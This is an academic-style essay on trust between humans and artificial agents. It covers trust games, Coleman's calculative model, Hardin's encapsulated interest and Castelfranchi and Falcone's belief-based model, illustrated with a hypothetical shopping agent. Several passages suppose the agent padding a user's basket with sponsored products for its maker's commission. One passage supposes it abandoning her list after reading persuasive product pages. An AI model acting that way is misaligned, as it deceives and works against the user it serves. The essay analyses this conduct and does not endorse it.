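# Human trust in artificial agents: what economic and game-theoretic models capture and what they leave out

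## Trust, reliance and the trust game

Trust is a willingness to depend on another party despite the risk of being let down. Economists and game theorists usually model it as a bet in which one party stakes something on what another will do, and the bet is rational if the odds are good enough. They test the model with games played for real money, and much research on cooperation between people and machines has adopted both the model and the games. Many philosophers, sociologists and psychologists think the model leaves out a lot, including the trusted party's motives, the social norms around trusting, the hurt of betrayal and the way people behave differently when they know someone trusts them.

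Suppose Ruth gives a software agent her card details and asks it to buy the week's groceries for less than $100. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), an agent can now fill a grocery cart and pay for it if the retailer allows it. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and had its language model, Claude, trade on their behalf. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

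Ruth is the trustor, the party who trusts, and the program is the trustee. The program is also an artificial agent, a machine that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Ruth's relying on it means only that she acts on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way. She may doubt that supposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the philosopher Richard Holton's view that people can plan around something happening while doubting that it will. Cooperation is conduct in which each party does its part in something that benefits both. Trust is an attitude of the trustor, and trustworthiness is whatever property of the trustee makes trust in it well placed.

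Each of these can occur without the others. People rely on alarm clocks, but a clock that fails disappoints its owner without betraying her. A burglar who relies on a family's habit of going out on Sundays neither trusts the family nor cooperates with them. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the example of an employee who may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. A car buyer may mistakenly trust a crooked salesman or distrust an honest one. Ruth would trust the agent without relying on it if she were willing to hand over the shopping but still went to the market herself because she likes it there.

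Predictability is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His staff can predict this, so they keep bad news from him. The example counts against equating trust with prediction, but not against the betting model, because telling this boss the truth is a bad bet.

Ruth also trusts the agent to do particular things, rather than trusting or distrusting it in general. The political scientist Russell Hardin described trust as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X", and most philosophers use that form or something close to it. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about workplaces, where a firm may trust a gifted analyst with the numbers but not with the first call to an important customer. Shoppers seem to make a similar distinction with software. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reports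 European research in which consumers appeared comfortable with advice from AI, but most were not ready to give an agent control of their money. A single score for "trust in AI" would not distinguish between the two.

### Two working definitions

Empirical researchers mostly use two definitions. The first comes from the organisational psychologist Denise Rousseau and colleagues, who in 1998 tried to find wording that several disciplines could share. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) quotes their definition, in which trust is a psychological state, the intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another's "intentions or behaviour". The "or" allows both sides of the later dispute to accept the definition. An economist can read it as being about expected behaviour and ignore intentions, while a philosopher who thinks motives are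 central to trust can read it as being about intentions and ignore behaviour.

Mayer and colleagues offered the second definition three years earlier, in 1995. They define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the other. They separate this willingness from the risky act that may follow from it, and they restrict the definition to a trustee whom the trustor can identify and perceives as acting with volition. The trustees in question were colleagues and managers, who easily meet that condition, but it is much less clear whether Ruth's agent does.

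The more influential part of their paper is an account of what makes a trustee seem trustworthy. They name three qualities:

- Ability is the set of skills that gives the trustee influence within some domain.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee sticks to a set of principles she finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not count, since someone may be consistently self-serving.

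Mayer and colleagues' running example is a junior employee choosing a mentor. A mentor with integrity but little knowledge of the company cannot help her much. One with both may still have no attachment to her, and she would then be unwise to confess her mistakes, because the mentor might use the information for the company's benefit at her expense. A kind mentor without ability could do damage by telling the wrong people the wrong things. A lack of any one quality can therefore undermine trust, although Mayer and colleagues treat all three as matters of degree and leave open how low each can be before trust fails. They are openly unsure whether an employee should judge a manager by his consistent generosity to her or by his cheating of others. They answer that this depends partly on her propensity to trust, a stable trait that differs between people and matters most when she knows nothing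 about the trustee.

They also propose that integrity matters most early on, when a newcomer can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two parties get to know each other.

Ruth's worries about her agent fit the same headings fairly well. It might buy the wrong flour, favour products that earn its maker a commission, or treat her $100 limit as optional. The second worry is harder to fit, because it is not obvious that a program can want to do her good, and the benevolence that matters may be that of the company that built it.

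### The investment game

Both definitions describe a state of mind, which is hard to observe. Economists wanted behaviour with money riding on it, and the game most of them now use comes from Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. They called it the investment game, and nearly everyone since has called it the trust game. It goes like this:

1. The experimenter gives each of two players $10.
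2. The first player, the trustor, decides how much of her $10 to send to the second. She may send nothing.
3. The experimenter triples whatever she sends.
4. The second player, the trustee, decides how much of the tripled sum to send back. He may keep all of it.

The players interact only once, and the procedure keeps their decisions completely anonymous. A selfish player therefore has no reputation, contract or threat of punishment to give them a reason to behave well. If both players care only about money, and each knows this about the other, the trustor will send nothing because she expects the trustee to keep everything.

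Thirty of the 32 trustors sent something. The average was $5.16, and five people sent the full $10. Trustees were more divided, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online handbook's summary of the experiment. Of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the trustor had sent. Trustors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent $10 got back $10.20. But across all 32 pairs, trustors got back an average of about 50 cents less than they had sent.

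That small loss matters for the betting model. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that many later experiments found the same loss, so if people saw trust purely as an investment, they would have to keep making bad investments. They might simply be too optimistic about strangers. Or they might get something from sending money besides the return, such as the satisfaction of giving, which is one reason to doubt that the amount sent measures trust alone.

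Berg and colleagues also ran a second treatment with the same payoffs, in which 28 new pairs first read a summary of what the original 32 had done. Trustors sent an average of $5.36, about as much as before, but trustees returned more, and the average trustor finished $1.10 ahead. The increase in returns was significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is weak evidence that people respond to what others in their group have done. The prediction for purely selfish players does not include such a response.

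The main result has held up well. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. They found that people send less when the counterpart is simulated, an early sign that trustors care whom or what they are playing with. Most of the early experiments used students, but the pattern does not seem to be limited to them. Kovacs and colleagues had 7,236 people play a version of the game online, in samples representative of the adult populations of six countries, including Japan, Germany and the United States. On average, trustors sent 60 percent of their money and trustees returned 34 percent of what they had available.

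### A yes-or-no version

The economist David Kreps had described a simpler version of the game before Berg and colleagues ran their experiment. In it, the trustor either trusts or does not, and the trustee either honours the trust or abuses it. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) used a game of this kind with the following payoffs in dollars.

| Outcome | Trustor | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
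| The trustor does not trust | 10 | 10 |
| The trustor trusts and the trustee honours it | 15 | 15 |
| The trustor trusts and the trustee betrays it | 8 | 22 |

With these numbers, the game meets the sociologist James Coleman's definition of a situation of trust, which *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) sets out. The trustor chooses freely, and the trustee moves later. The trustee can honour or abuse trust only if the trustor gives it to him, and if he abuses it, she ends up worse off than if she had never trusted him. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi add that trust should also bring an overall benefit. It does here, because the players receive $20 between them without trust and $30 with it, whatever the trustee does.

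Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move and working towards the first. The trustee moves last. If the trustor has trusted him, he chooses between 15 and 22, and if he cares only about money he takes the 22. The trustor anticipates this and refuses, because trusting would leave her with 8 and refusing leaves her with 10. Both players get 10, even though both would have preferred 15.

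The trustor refuses because she is certain that the trustee cares only about money. Her own selfishness is not enough to produce this result. Even a thoroughly selfish trustor would trust a trustee she believed to be decent, since she would end up with 15 instead of 10.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser ran the game with 31 pairs in a laboratory at Harvard Business School and asked the trustees to commit themselves in advance. Nine of the 31 trustees, or 29 percent, chose to honour trust, each giving up $7 for a stranger. The prediction that trustees would act selfishly was therefore right about most of them but wrong about a large minority. The trustors stated the minimum share of honourable trustees they would need to take the chance. The average answer was 54 percent, although a trustor interested only in her average earnings would accept anything above roughly 29 percent.

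In the investment game, trustors sent more than the returns justified, whereas in this experiment they demanded better odds than the money required. The findings need not conflict, since participants faced different questions in the two experiments, but both are hard to explain with a model that includes only money and probabilities.

An economist can respond by including more in the payoffs. Suppose that betraying a stranger makes a trustee feel guilty, and that he would pay *g* dollars to avoid the feeling. Betrayal is then worth 22 − *g* to him, and he honours trust whenever *g* is greater than 7. A trustor who thinks there are enough such people should trust, and backward induction works as before with the new payoffs. A strength of this approach is that we can calculate exactly how much guilt would be needed and what should happen if the temptation grew. But one can always find some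 value of *g* that fits the behaviour after the fact. The extra term explains something only if it predicts what the same people do in another setting, or if it can be measured independently.

Other gaps are harder to fill by adjusting a payoff. *Heuristic Trust* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard game is played once between strangers who cannot communicate, which rules out promises and shared history. Researchers read a trustee's returns as a sign of benevolence, but *A Model of Trust* (2022) observes that the game is not well suited to studying competence. Returning money takes no skill, but buying groceries does, and Ruth may care more about whether her agent can do the job than about whether it will cheat her.

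In the table, Ruth gets 10 if she does her own shopping, 15 from a well-chosen basket, and 8 from a basket padded with sponsored products. It is less clear who receives the 22 in the right-hand column. The program has no obvious use for money, but the company behind it does. One could treat the company as the real trustee, or treat whatever goals the program pursues as its payoffs. The calculation works either way, but Ruth might not feel the same about being cheated in the two cases, or feel about either as she would about a neighbour who took her card and kept the change.

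How much of Ruth's trust in the neighbour or the program can payoffs and beliefs about behaviour capture, and what do they leave out?

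## Trust as a calculated bet

According to Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the decision to trust depends only on payoffs and beliefs about behaviour. Like a gambler, a trustor considers how much she could win, how much she could lose and how likely she is to win. On this calculative account of trust, to trust someone is to judge that the expected gain from relying on him is greater than the expected loss.

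Coleman's main example comes from a book about merchant bankers. Late one Friday, a Norwegian shipowner phoned the London bank Hambros because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. Waiting until after the weekend would have cost him at least £20,000. The manager at Hambros telexed a bank in Amsterdam, and within three minutes that bank had promised the yard its money, though nobody had signed anything. The manager described such a decision as "a simple mathematical equation with one unknown quantity", namely whether it would work out.

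The social scientist Diego Gambetta called that unknown quantity trust. His 1988 definition, which Cohen (2014) quotes in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, describes trust as "a particular level of subjective probability", meaning a person's own degree of confidence that something will happen. When we say we trust someone, Gambetta thought, we mean we are confident enough that he will do something good for us, or at least not harmful, to consider cooperating with him. Coleman is more interested in the act of placing the bet than in this estimate.

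### How good the odds must be

Let *p* be the trustor's estimate of the probability that the trustee will honour her trust. In the yes-or-no game, trusting is worth 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) to her on average and refusing is worth 10, so she should trust when

15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) ≥ 10, which gives *p* ≥ (10 − 8)/(15 − 8) = 2/7, or about 29 percent.

Coleman writes the condition as a ratio. A trustor who neither likes nor dislikes risk should trust if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*/*G*, where *L* is what she could lose and *G* is what she could gain. Here *L* is 2 and *G* is 5, which gives the same threshold. Trusting a randomly chosen trustee in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's study would have earned $10.03 on average, three cents more than refusing.

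The formula explains, among other things, why people trust less readily when more is at stake. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, imagine the organiser of a protest group under a repressive government, who will go to prison if a recruit informs on her. If prison is fifty times as bad for her as a good recruit is useful, she needs to be about 98 percent sure that he won't inform. She may therefore be right to turn away someone she would lend money to.

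Another is that people look for information in some cases and not in others. Suppose Ruth, the shopper with the software agent, could find out in advance whether it would pad her basket with sponsored products. If her estimate of *p* is exactly 2/7, finding out is worth $1.43 to her, because she could then use the agent only when it is honest. If her estimate is 95 percent, finding out is worth ten cents. In general, Coleman argues, information is valuable when it moves the estimate well clear of the threshold, in either direction.

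The model also covers third parties, who can act as advisers or guarantors. Coleman tells of a farmer whose baler broke with rain on the way. A neighbour fetched another farmer, who baled the whole field for the price of the fuel although he had never met the man he was helping. The neighbour acted as an adviser, whose word raised the second farmer's estimate of *p*. Hambros acted as a guarantor. The Amsterdam bank did not need to trust the shipowner, because Hambros would repay it if he defaulted. Ruth's card company could similarly refund whatever the agent wrongly bought, which would reduce *L* and make the agent worth using even at a low *p*.

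Banu (2024), in *How Do We Even Trust?*, objects that people are poor at estimating probabilities and rarely know enough to do so. Coleman partly concedes this when he says that *p* is often the least well known of the three quantities. I think the objection is generally less damaging than it looks only if people can arrive at *p* without guessing.

### When the same people meet again

One way is to work out what the trustee has reason to do. Suppose the two players meet round after round, and the trustor trusts the trustee until he betrays her, then never trusts him again. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be what a dollar in the next round is worth to the trustee now. It lies between 0 and 1 and is lower if he is impatient or if the relationship may end before the next round.

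A trustee who always honours trust gets 15 in every round, which is worth 15/(1 − *δ*) in total. One who betrays gets 22 now and 10 in every later round, which is worth 22 + 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Honouring trust is at least as good when

15 ≥ 22(1 − *δ*) + 10*δ*, which gives *δ* ≥ 7/12, or about 0.58.

Betraying her gains him $7 once and costs him $5 in every later round. If he discounts future rounds only because the relationship might end, about a 58 percent chance of another round is enough to keep him honest, even if he has no conscience and no affection for her.

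The trustor has more reason to be careful when the trustee can gain more from betrayal. If a single betrayal would bring him $40 instead of $22, *δ* has to be at least 25/30, or 0.83. If both players know which round is the last, a selfish trustee will betray her in it, so she will refuse to trust him then. He therefore has nothing to lose by betraying her in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. Repetition makes trust possible between selfish people but doesn't guarantee it. Even when *δ* is high enough, mutual refusal remains stable, because neither player can do better by changing course alone.

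Even if a trustee never meets the same trustor twice, his reputation gives him a reason to be honest, as a continuing relationship would, provided later trustors hear what he did. In *Trust as a Commodity*, the economist Partha Dasgupta treats reputation as a capital asset. He points out that honest and dishonest people both invest in it, and both may behave honestly. A good record is therefore decent evidence of what someone will do while his reputation is worth keeping, but much weaker evidence of what he will do afterwards.

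Online, a trustee may also be able to escape a bad record by returning under a new name. If newcomers go without trust for one round, he loses only $5 by betraying someone for $7, so he will keep doing it. Two rounds without trust deter him if *δ* is at least about 0.79. *Rational Trust Modeling* (Nojoumian, 2017) builds this kind of deterrent into a trust score for online sellers. Sellers can offer a sound product for $3 or a defective one for $2, and buyers who cannot tell them apart choose the cheaper one. The score gives sellers more credit for good conduct the longer they have been trading, so a cheat who returns as a newcomer loses that advantage. It also penalises established sellers less for cheating, which could tempt them to cheat occasionally.

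Research on contracts and sanctions has found that people are less trusting and less trustworthy after enforcement ends than if there had never been any. Kuwabara, in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, simulated an online market and found that reputation systems, unlike contractual enforcement, could strengthen people's general trust and trustworthiness. This suggests that people who behave well for the sake of a score won't necessarily stop when the score disappears, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest calculative model, in which incentives that no longer exist should make no difference.

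### Hardin's encapsulated interest

Hardin based his definition of trust on continuing relationships. On his view, I trust you when I think you have reason to take my interests into account because you want our relationship to continue. My interests are then "encapsulated" in yours. This requires more than Gambetta's definition. If my neighbour's selfish plans happen to suit me this week, I can expect a good result from him even though he is not taking my interests into account.

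Hardin's view applies easily to Ruth if she treats the company behind her agent as the trustee. The company wants her to keep using the service, so it has a reason to buy her the right flour. But it only has to keep her satisfied, and she may not notice if it slips in a few sponsored products. Suppose she notices each betrayal with probability *q*, and stops trusting once she notices one. The trustee's condition becomes *δ* ≥ 7/(7 + 5*q*). If she notices every betrayal, the threshold is 7/12 as before, but if she notices one in ten, it rises to 0.93.

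The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar counterexample to Hardin's account. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about having sex with them. Since he looks after enough of their interests to preserve the relationship, Hardin's account seems to make him trustworthy. The women would disagree if they knew why he employed them. Hardin could answer that trust is always trust to do something in particular, so they can trust him to pay their wages but not to respect them. That answer correctly predicts how he will behave, but if learning his motive would spoil their trust even about the wages, it doesn't explain why.

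Banu has a different objection, that Hardin defines "interest" too broadly. Hardin allows that someone may value a relationship for money, love or friendship. Almost any reason for being trustworthy then counts as an interest, and the account no longer distinguishes a friend from a supplier.

### Williamson's case for dropping the word

The economist Oliver Williamson accepted the calculation in the Hambros case and objected to calling it trust. The argument of Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, goes roughly as follows:

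1. Coleman and Gambetta define trust as a favourable judgement of the risks of relying on someone.
2. Hambros made such a judgement. It knew the shipowner better than other banks did and had the best prospect of future business with him.
3. That judgement fully explains the loan, so adding that the manager trusted the shipowner explains nothing more.
4. In ordinary speech, "trust" suggests something other than calculation, so using the word here is also misleading.
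5. Economists should therefore drop the word when they study commerce and talk about calculated risk instead.

Cohen takes the argument much further than Williamson did. He regards trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, a willingness to be vulnerable, as calculative too. Whether the expectation behind it comes from a spreadsheet or a gut feeling doesn't matter, because the definition covers what trust is, not how people arrive at it. If Cohen is right, many management researchers would have to give up their central term.

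The step from 3 to 5 is the weak one. A drought is just a long lack of rain, but farmers still find the word useful. "Trust" could likewise be a convenient name for bets on what another person will choose to do, and the word would be useful if people treated those bets differently from other bets. Experiments can test whether they do.

Williamson also made the stronger claim that "calculative trust" is a contradiction in terms. He thought someone who really trusts does not monitor the trustee (some evolutionary models define trust as monitoring less often), is inclined to forgive him, and treats the relationship as a whole instead of deal by deal. Someone who calculates should watch for hazards and deal with whoever offers the greatest expected gain. Williamson concluded that trust belongs among family, friends and lovers.

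Calculation does not necessarily exclude trust, though it can reduce the need for it. Nickel and Vaesen describe a client who hires a dredging company, investigates its entire history, takes out insurance and plans to monitor each stage of the work. We might naturally say that this client does not fully trust the company, or no longer needs to. Cohen, however, separates what trust is from the reasons for it. In his view, to trust someone is to rely on his commitment to do something, and a firm may decide to rely on a supplier's commitment because it has worked out that doing so is profitable. A second firm might deal with the same supplier without a contract simply because the supplier stands to make money from the deal. Only the first firm would be trusting the supplier, even though both would behave the same way.

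*You can have your trust and calculativeness, too* defends combining trust with calculation by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the trustor knows the probabilities and can protect herself accordingly, but under uncertainty she remains open to betrayal however carefully she calculates. Reich-Graefe (2014), in *Calculative trust*, argues instead that non-calculative trust is the contradiction, because people who cooperate do calculate and hide it from each other and from themselves. This claim warrants caution because it is hard to refute. Cognitive scientists reply to Williamson that *p* itself rests on beliefs about the trustee's ability and will.

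### Putting motives into the utility function

Game theorists can add a term to the payoffs for any motive or norm that a critic names, as they do for the trustee's guilt. The payoffs are then utilities, numbers that rank outcomes by how much a person prefers them. She may prefer an outcome because it is fair or because she would be ashamed of the alternative.

This is almost too easy. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustors wanted a 54 percent chance of an honourable trustee, when 2/7 would have been enough. They behaved as if losing $2 were as bad as losing $5.87. Labelling the extra $3.87 "dislike of betrayal" gives it a name and explains nothing so far. But other labels are available, and they lead to different predictions:

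- If the trustors simply dislike risk, they should want the same odds from a lottery that affects nobody else.
- If they dislike ending up $14 behind the other player, they should want those odds from a lottery that pays both players the same unequal amounts.
- If they dislike betrayal in particular, they should accept worse odds from either lottery than from a person.

Once someone runs the lotteries, the term can turn out to be wrong, and that makes it worth having.

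A term can also carry over from one game to another. Suppose a trustee dislikes being ahead, and each dollar of his lead bothers him as much as losing *b* dollars would. Betrayal puts him $14 ahead and is worth 22 − 14*b* to him, while honouring trust is worth 15, so he honours it if *b* is more than 1/2. With the same *b*, he should also split $10 equally if he is given it to share with a stranger as he likes. So anyone who honours trust purely because he dislikes being ahead should also give away half of a windfall, and if many honourable trustees keep the windfall, they must have another motive. Banu adds that such preferences better explain why trustees return money than why trustors send it.

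Adding norms to a model of trust can produce unexpected predictions. *Equilibrium trust* (Anderlini and Terlizzese, 2017) gives cheating a cost that depends partly on the individual and partly on society, and the social part falls as more people cheat. Suppose betraying someone gains $7 and costs $10 multiplied by the share of people who honour trust. If everyone honours it, betrayal costs $10, so everyone goes on honouring it. If nobody does, betrayal costs nothing, so everyone goes on betraying. The same people with the same preferences can end up in either state, and the tipping point is at 70 percent, where the cost of betrayal equals the gain. A society could therefore lose its trust in a bad year and fail to recover it when conditions improve.

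In *Rational Models*, the sociologist Werner Raub (2017) sensibly recommends starting with the simplest model that still contains the thing to be explained, and adding such terms only when its predictions fail or depend too heavily on a simplification. Each version should have implications that researchers can test. Hardin's broad notion of interest is hard to test because it is difficult to imagine conduct that would count against it.

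Even a utility function that predicted every choice would not settle whether trust is a bet. Cohen's two firms make the same choice for different reasons, and his claim is about the reasons. Game theorists may fairly reply that they only set out to explain choices, but then they have shown only that people who trust often act like people who bet.

### Games for people and robots

In *Committing to interdependence*, Yosef Razin and Karen Feigh (2021) examine how useful game-theoretic accounts of trust are for robots. They observe that researchers on human–robot interaction have split trust into more and more dimensions, often measured by questionnaires, but have rarely asked what the trustee stands to gain. Game theory instead provides a definite list of conditions. The trustor must be worse off if the trustee betrays her than if she had not trusted him, and better off if he honours her trust.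 The trustee must be tempted to betray her, but he must also do better by honouring her trust than if she had not trusted him.

Their example is a driver deciding whether to use her car's self-driving mode. They give illustrative values of 50 if she uses it and it works, and −100 if it fails. If she drives herself, she gets −50 if she has an accident and regrets not using a system that worked, and 30 if she learns that the system was faulty. With these values, she should use it if she thinks it has at least a 57 percent chance of working. If she felt no regret and got 30 from driving herself in either case, she would need 87 percent. The formula shows how much her decision depends on regret, which a questionnaire score for trust would not, but someone would still have to measure the regret.

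The example also shows a problem with the standard conditions for a trust game, which require that the trustee be tempted to betray the truster. The manufacturer gains if the car works and suffers if it fails, so it has no such temptation. The usual definition therefore excludes this case, although the driver is trusting the car with her life. Razin and Feigh do not require temptation in the games they analyse, partly because earlier research on human–robot trust had not required it, and partly because they wanted to test how the trustee's incentives affect trust.

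Razin and Feigh's first study used data from a competition in which 116 students had played 240 different games. The organisers had set aside half the games for fitting models and half for testing predictions, so the data are well suited to testing whether adding motives to a model improves its predictions. Razin and Feigh kept the 106 games that met the first two conditions. A model of purely selfish players accounted for 75 percent of the variance in trustors' choices and 98 percent in trustees'. Models with terms for fairness or reciprocity sometimes fitted the first half much better, but many of them predicted the second half no better than the selfish model, or only slightly better. In many of these games honouring trust was also profitable, so the 98 percent figure does not show that trustees betray trust whenever betrayal is more profitable.

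The best predictions of trustors' choices came from interdependence theory, an offshoot of game theory that examines how much control each player has over the other's payoffs. The two measures that mattered most were how much the trustee gains by honouring trust and an index of trust devised by the psychologist John Gottman. Razin and Feigh present these results as a success over standard game theory. The results do improve on the assumption that everyone is certain to be selfish, but they are also very close to what Coleman predicted. In these games the trustor gets the same amount from refusing whatever the trustee would have done, so Gottman's index is exactly one minus Coleman's threshold, or 5/7 in the game with the 2/7 threshold. The trustors were therefore responding to how good the odds had to be and to how much reason the trustee had to honour trust.

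In the second study, 60 people each read eight scenarios, half about trusting a person and half about trusting a machine, such as a GPS device or a robot giving directions in a fire. Each scenario came with a table of payoffs. Most of the standard game-theoretic models predicted new choices little better than chance. The interdependence models did better. One of them classified every choice correctly in the data used to fit it, but its error rate was considerably higher on new data, so the perfect score probably reflects overfitting. The models fitted choices about people and machines roughly equally well, although the standard ones did somewhat better with people. The participants were given the payoffs, whereas Ruth would have to work out what her agent's maker gains from a padded basket.

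## Trust as a set of beliefs about ability and will

To use the betting formula, Ruth has to estimate *p*, the chance of a good basket. She might put it at 54 percent because the software is clumsy, or because its maker takes commissions from brands. The formula gives the same bet in both cases, although she would do quite different things to improve her odds.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, make this difference central to their objection to the economic model. The two cognitive scientists were writing for designers of software agents, some of whom had also begun to treat trust as a probability. They agree with Williamson that if trust were only a subjective probability, economists could do without the word. But they think a trustor derives her probability from beliefs about the trustee and his circumstances, and that trust consists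 of those beliefs.

Castelfranchi and Falcone give the example of an anxious father, Mr Brown, whose daughter is out with a young man from his son's school. Mr Brown will ask his son about the young man's character, upbringing and morals. He won't ask for the probability that the young man will attack her, and he won't care about the young man's artistic talent or the colour of his car. Coleman says that information is valuable to a trustor, but Castelfranchi and Falcone say his theory cannot explain why some information matters and some does not.

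A statistician could say that a fact matters if it is more common among dangerous people than among harmless ones. An insurer with thousands of records can use that test, but Mr Brown has no statistics on young men and their cars. He dismisses the colour because he already has a rough idea of what makes someone dangerous.

### The seven beliefs

For Castelfranchi and Falcone, trust always involves a goal of the trustor's and an action that would achieve it. Someone who wanted nothing could still predict what other people would do, but could not trust them to do it. Ruth's goal is a week's food, and the action is the shopping. If she fully trusts her agent, she believes the following:

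- Competence: the agent is able to do the shopping.
- Disposition: it will actually do it.
- Dependence: she needs the agent, or is at least better off using it than not.
- Fulfilment: she will end up with the food.
- Willingness: the agent has decided to do the shopping and intends to do it.
- Persistence: it will stick to that intention, and has no serious conflict that might change its mind.
- Self-confidence: it knows that it can do the shopping.

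These beliefs overlap. If the trustee has a mind, its disposition consists of willingness and persistence. The belief in fulfilment mostly follows from the others, although Ruth could also expect food to arrive without knowing who would bring it. The belief in dependence is more about her situation than the agent's qualities.

*Trust Theory* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2010) reduces the trustor's evaluation of the trustee to two necessary parts, competence and willingness. If the trustee has no intentions, predictability replaces willingness. Ruth can therefore ask whether her agent will do the shopping without first deciding whether it wants anything.

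Competence is roughly what Mayer and colleagues call ability. Their other two qualities, benevolence and integrity, are reasons to expect willingness, but there are many others. A courier paid to deliver a parcel may be just as willing as a friend who does it out of kindness. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat reliance on someone's readiness to help, or on his morality, as narrower kinds of trust. A philosopher who thinks motives are essential to trust would say that this makes the most important part optional.

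They also distinguish active trust, the expectation that someone will do something useful, from passive trust, the expectation that someone will do no harm. Ruth needs both. She might be sure that the agent will not leak her card number but doubt that it can tell plain flour from self-raising.

### Trust in the agent and trust in the situation

Even a capable and willing agent will fail to buy flour if the shop has run out or its website is down. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore separate internal grounds for trust (the trustee's ability and will) from external grounds (the opportunities and obstacles around the trustee). We can trust a friend completely and still expect him to fail because the task is impossible, or doubt someone even when we think the task is easy.

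If the doubt is about external conditions, the trustor can look for guarantees, better infrastructure or a way round the obstacle. If it is about the trustee, she has to try to improve the trustee's skill or motivation, or find someone else. Trust in the conditions and trust in the trustee can also compensate for each other. A refund guarantee makes up for doubts about a seller, and strong trust in the seller makes up for a riskier setting.

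### Multiplying the beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of trust for MAS*, had already proposed deriving a "degree of trust" from these beliefs and using it to decide whether to delegate a task (MAS stands for multi-agent systems). In the 2000 paper, the formula is

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness,

where

willingness = intention × persistence.

Each term is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the trustor believes the condition holds. Because the terms multiply, a trustor who is certain that one condition fails has no trust, whatever the other values are. Moderate doubts also compound. If Ruth puts opportunity, ability, intention and persistence at 0.9 each, her degree of trust is only about 0.66.

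Suppose Ruth is choosing between two shopping agents and nothing external will obstruct either one, so opportunity is 1. One agent is clumsy but tries to buy what she wants. The other is skilful but inclined to favour sponsored products.

| Agent | Ability | Willingness | Degree of trust | With perfect ability | With perfect willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
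| Biased | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Under the betting model, the two agents are equivalent. With the earlier payoffs of $15 for a good basket, $8 for a bad one and $10 for doing her own shopping, either agent is worth $11.78 to Ruth on average, so she should use either one rather than shop herself.

Whether her agent is clumsy or biased matters a great deal if Ruth can do something about its faults. Better training would make the clumsy agent worth up to $2.52 more per shopping trip, while making it more willing would add at most 42 cents. For the biased agent the figures are reversed, and Ruth would do better to change its incentives, for instance by paying its maker a fee instead of the commission. A person with the same fault might also respond to persuasion.

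The agents would also perform differently in a shop that carries no sponsored products. The biased agent would have nothing to favour there, so its degree of trust would rise to 0.9, while the clumsy agent's would stay at 0.6 or lower. Using such a shop would help Ruth find out which kind of agent she has. If it reliably buys the right flour there and the wrong flour elsewhere, lack of skill is probably not the problem.

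Splitting willingness into intention and persistence makes the diagnosis more precise. The biased agent may score 0.6 because its maker built it to favour certain brands, which is a fault of intention. Or it may start out following Ruth's list but abandon her choices after reading persuasive product pages, which is a fault of persistence. Keeping it away from such pages would help only in the second case.

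Researchers on artificial agents still use similar distinctions. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes two ways a robot can strain its teammates' trust, by making mistakes and by pursuing priorities that conflict with the team's. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes reliability failures from strategic deception.

### A limit on acceptable damage

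A trustor can have a high degree of trust in someone and still decide not to rely on them. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a threshold for acceptable damage. If the worst outcome would exceed it, the trustor refuses, however unlikely that outcome is and however much she could gain.

Suppose Ruth's agent offers to manage her savings of $50,000 as well. This would spare her $5 worth of effort a month, with a one in 100,000 chance each month of losing everything. Her expected loss is 50 cents a month, so she gains $4.50 on average. Many people would probably still say no. An economist can explain this without a threshold, because losing all her savings may hurt Ruth far more than 50,000 times as much as losing one dollar. On that explanation, though, she would accept if the chance of loss were small enough, whereas with a threshold she would refuse however small it was.

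Taken literally, the threshold is too strict, since people accept a small risk of death when they drive to the shops for milk. It makes more sense as protection against bad estimates. Ruth doesn't know whether the chance of disaster is one in 100,000 or one in 1,000, and in the second case the expected loss would be $50 a month. A cap on what she can lose protects her either way. Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest that good artificial decision makers should have such limits too. A $100 spending limit on a shopping agent is one example.

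They use the two parts of the decision to distinguish two kinds of overconfidence. A trustor may think better of the trustee than the evidence warrants, or she may judge him correctly but accept too much risk. More information would help only the first trustor. A trustor can also spend too much effort checking someone who was already good enough. They advise trustors to stop collecting evidence when the next piece would take more effort than it is worth, which is consistent with Coleman's approach.

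### Is it still only a probability?

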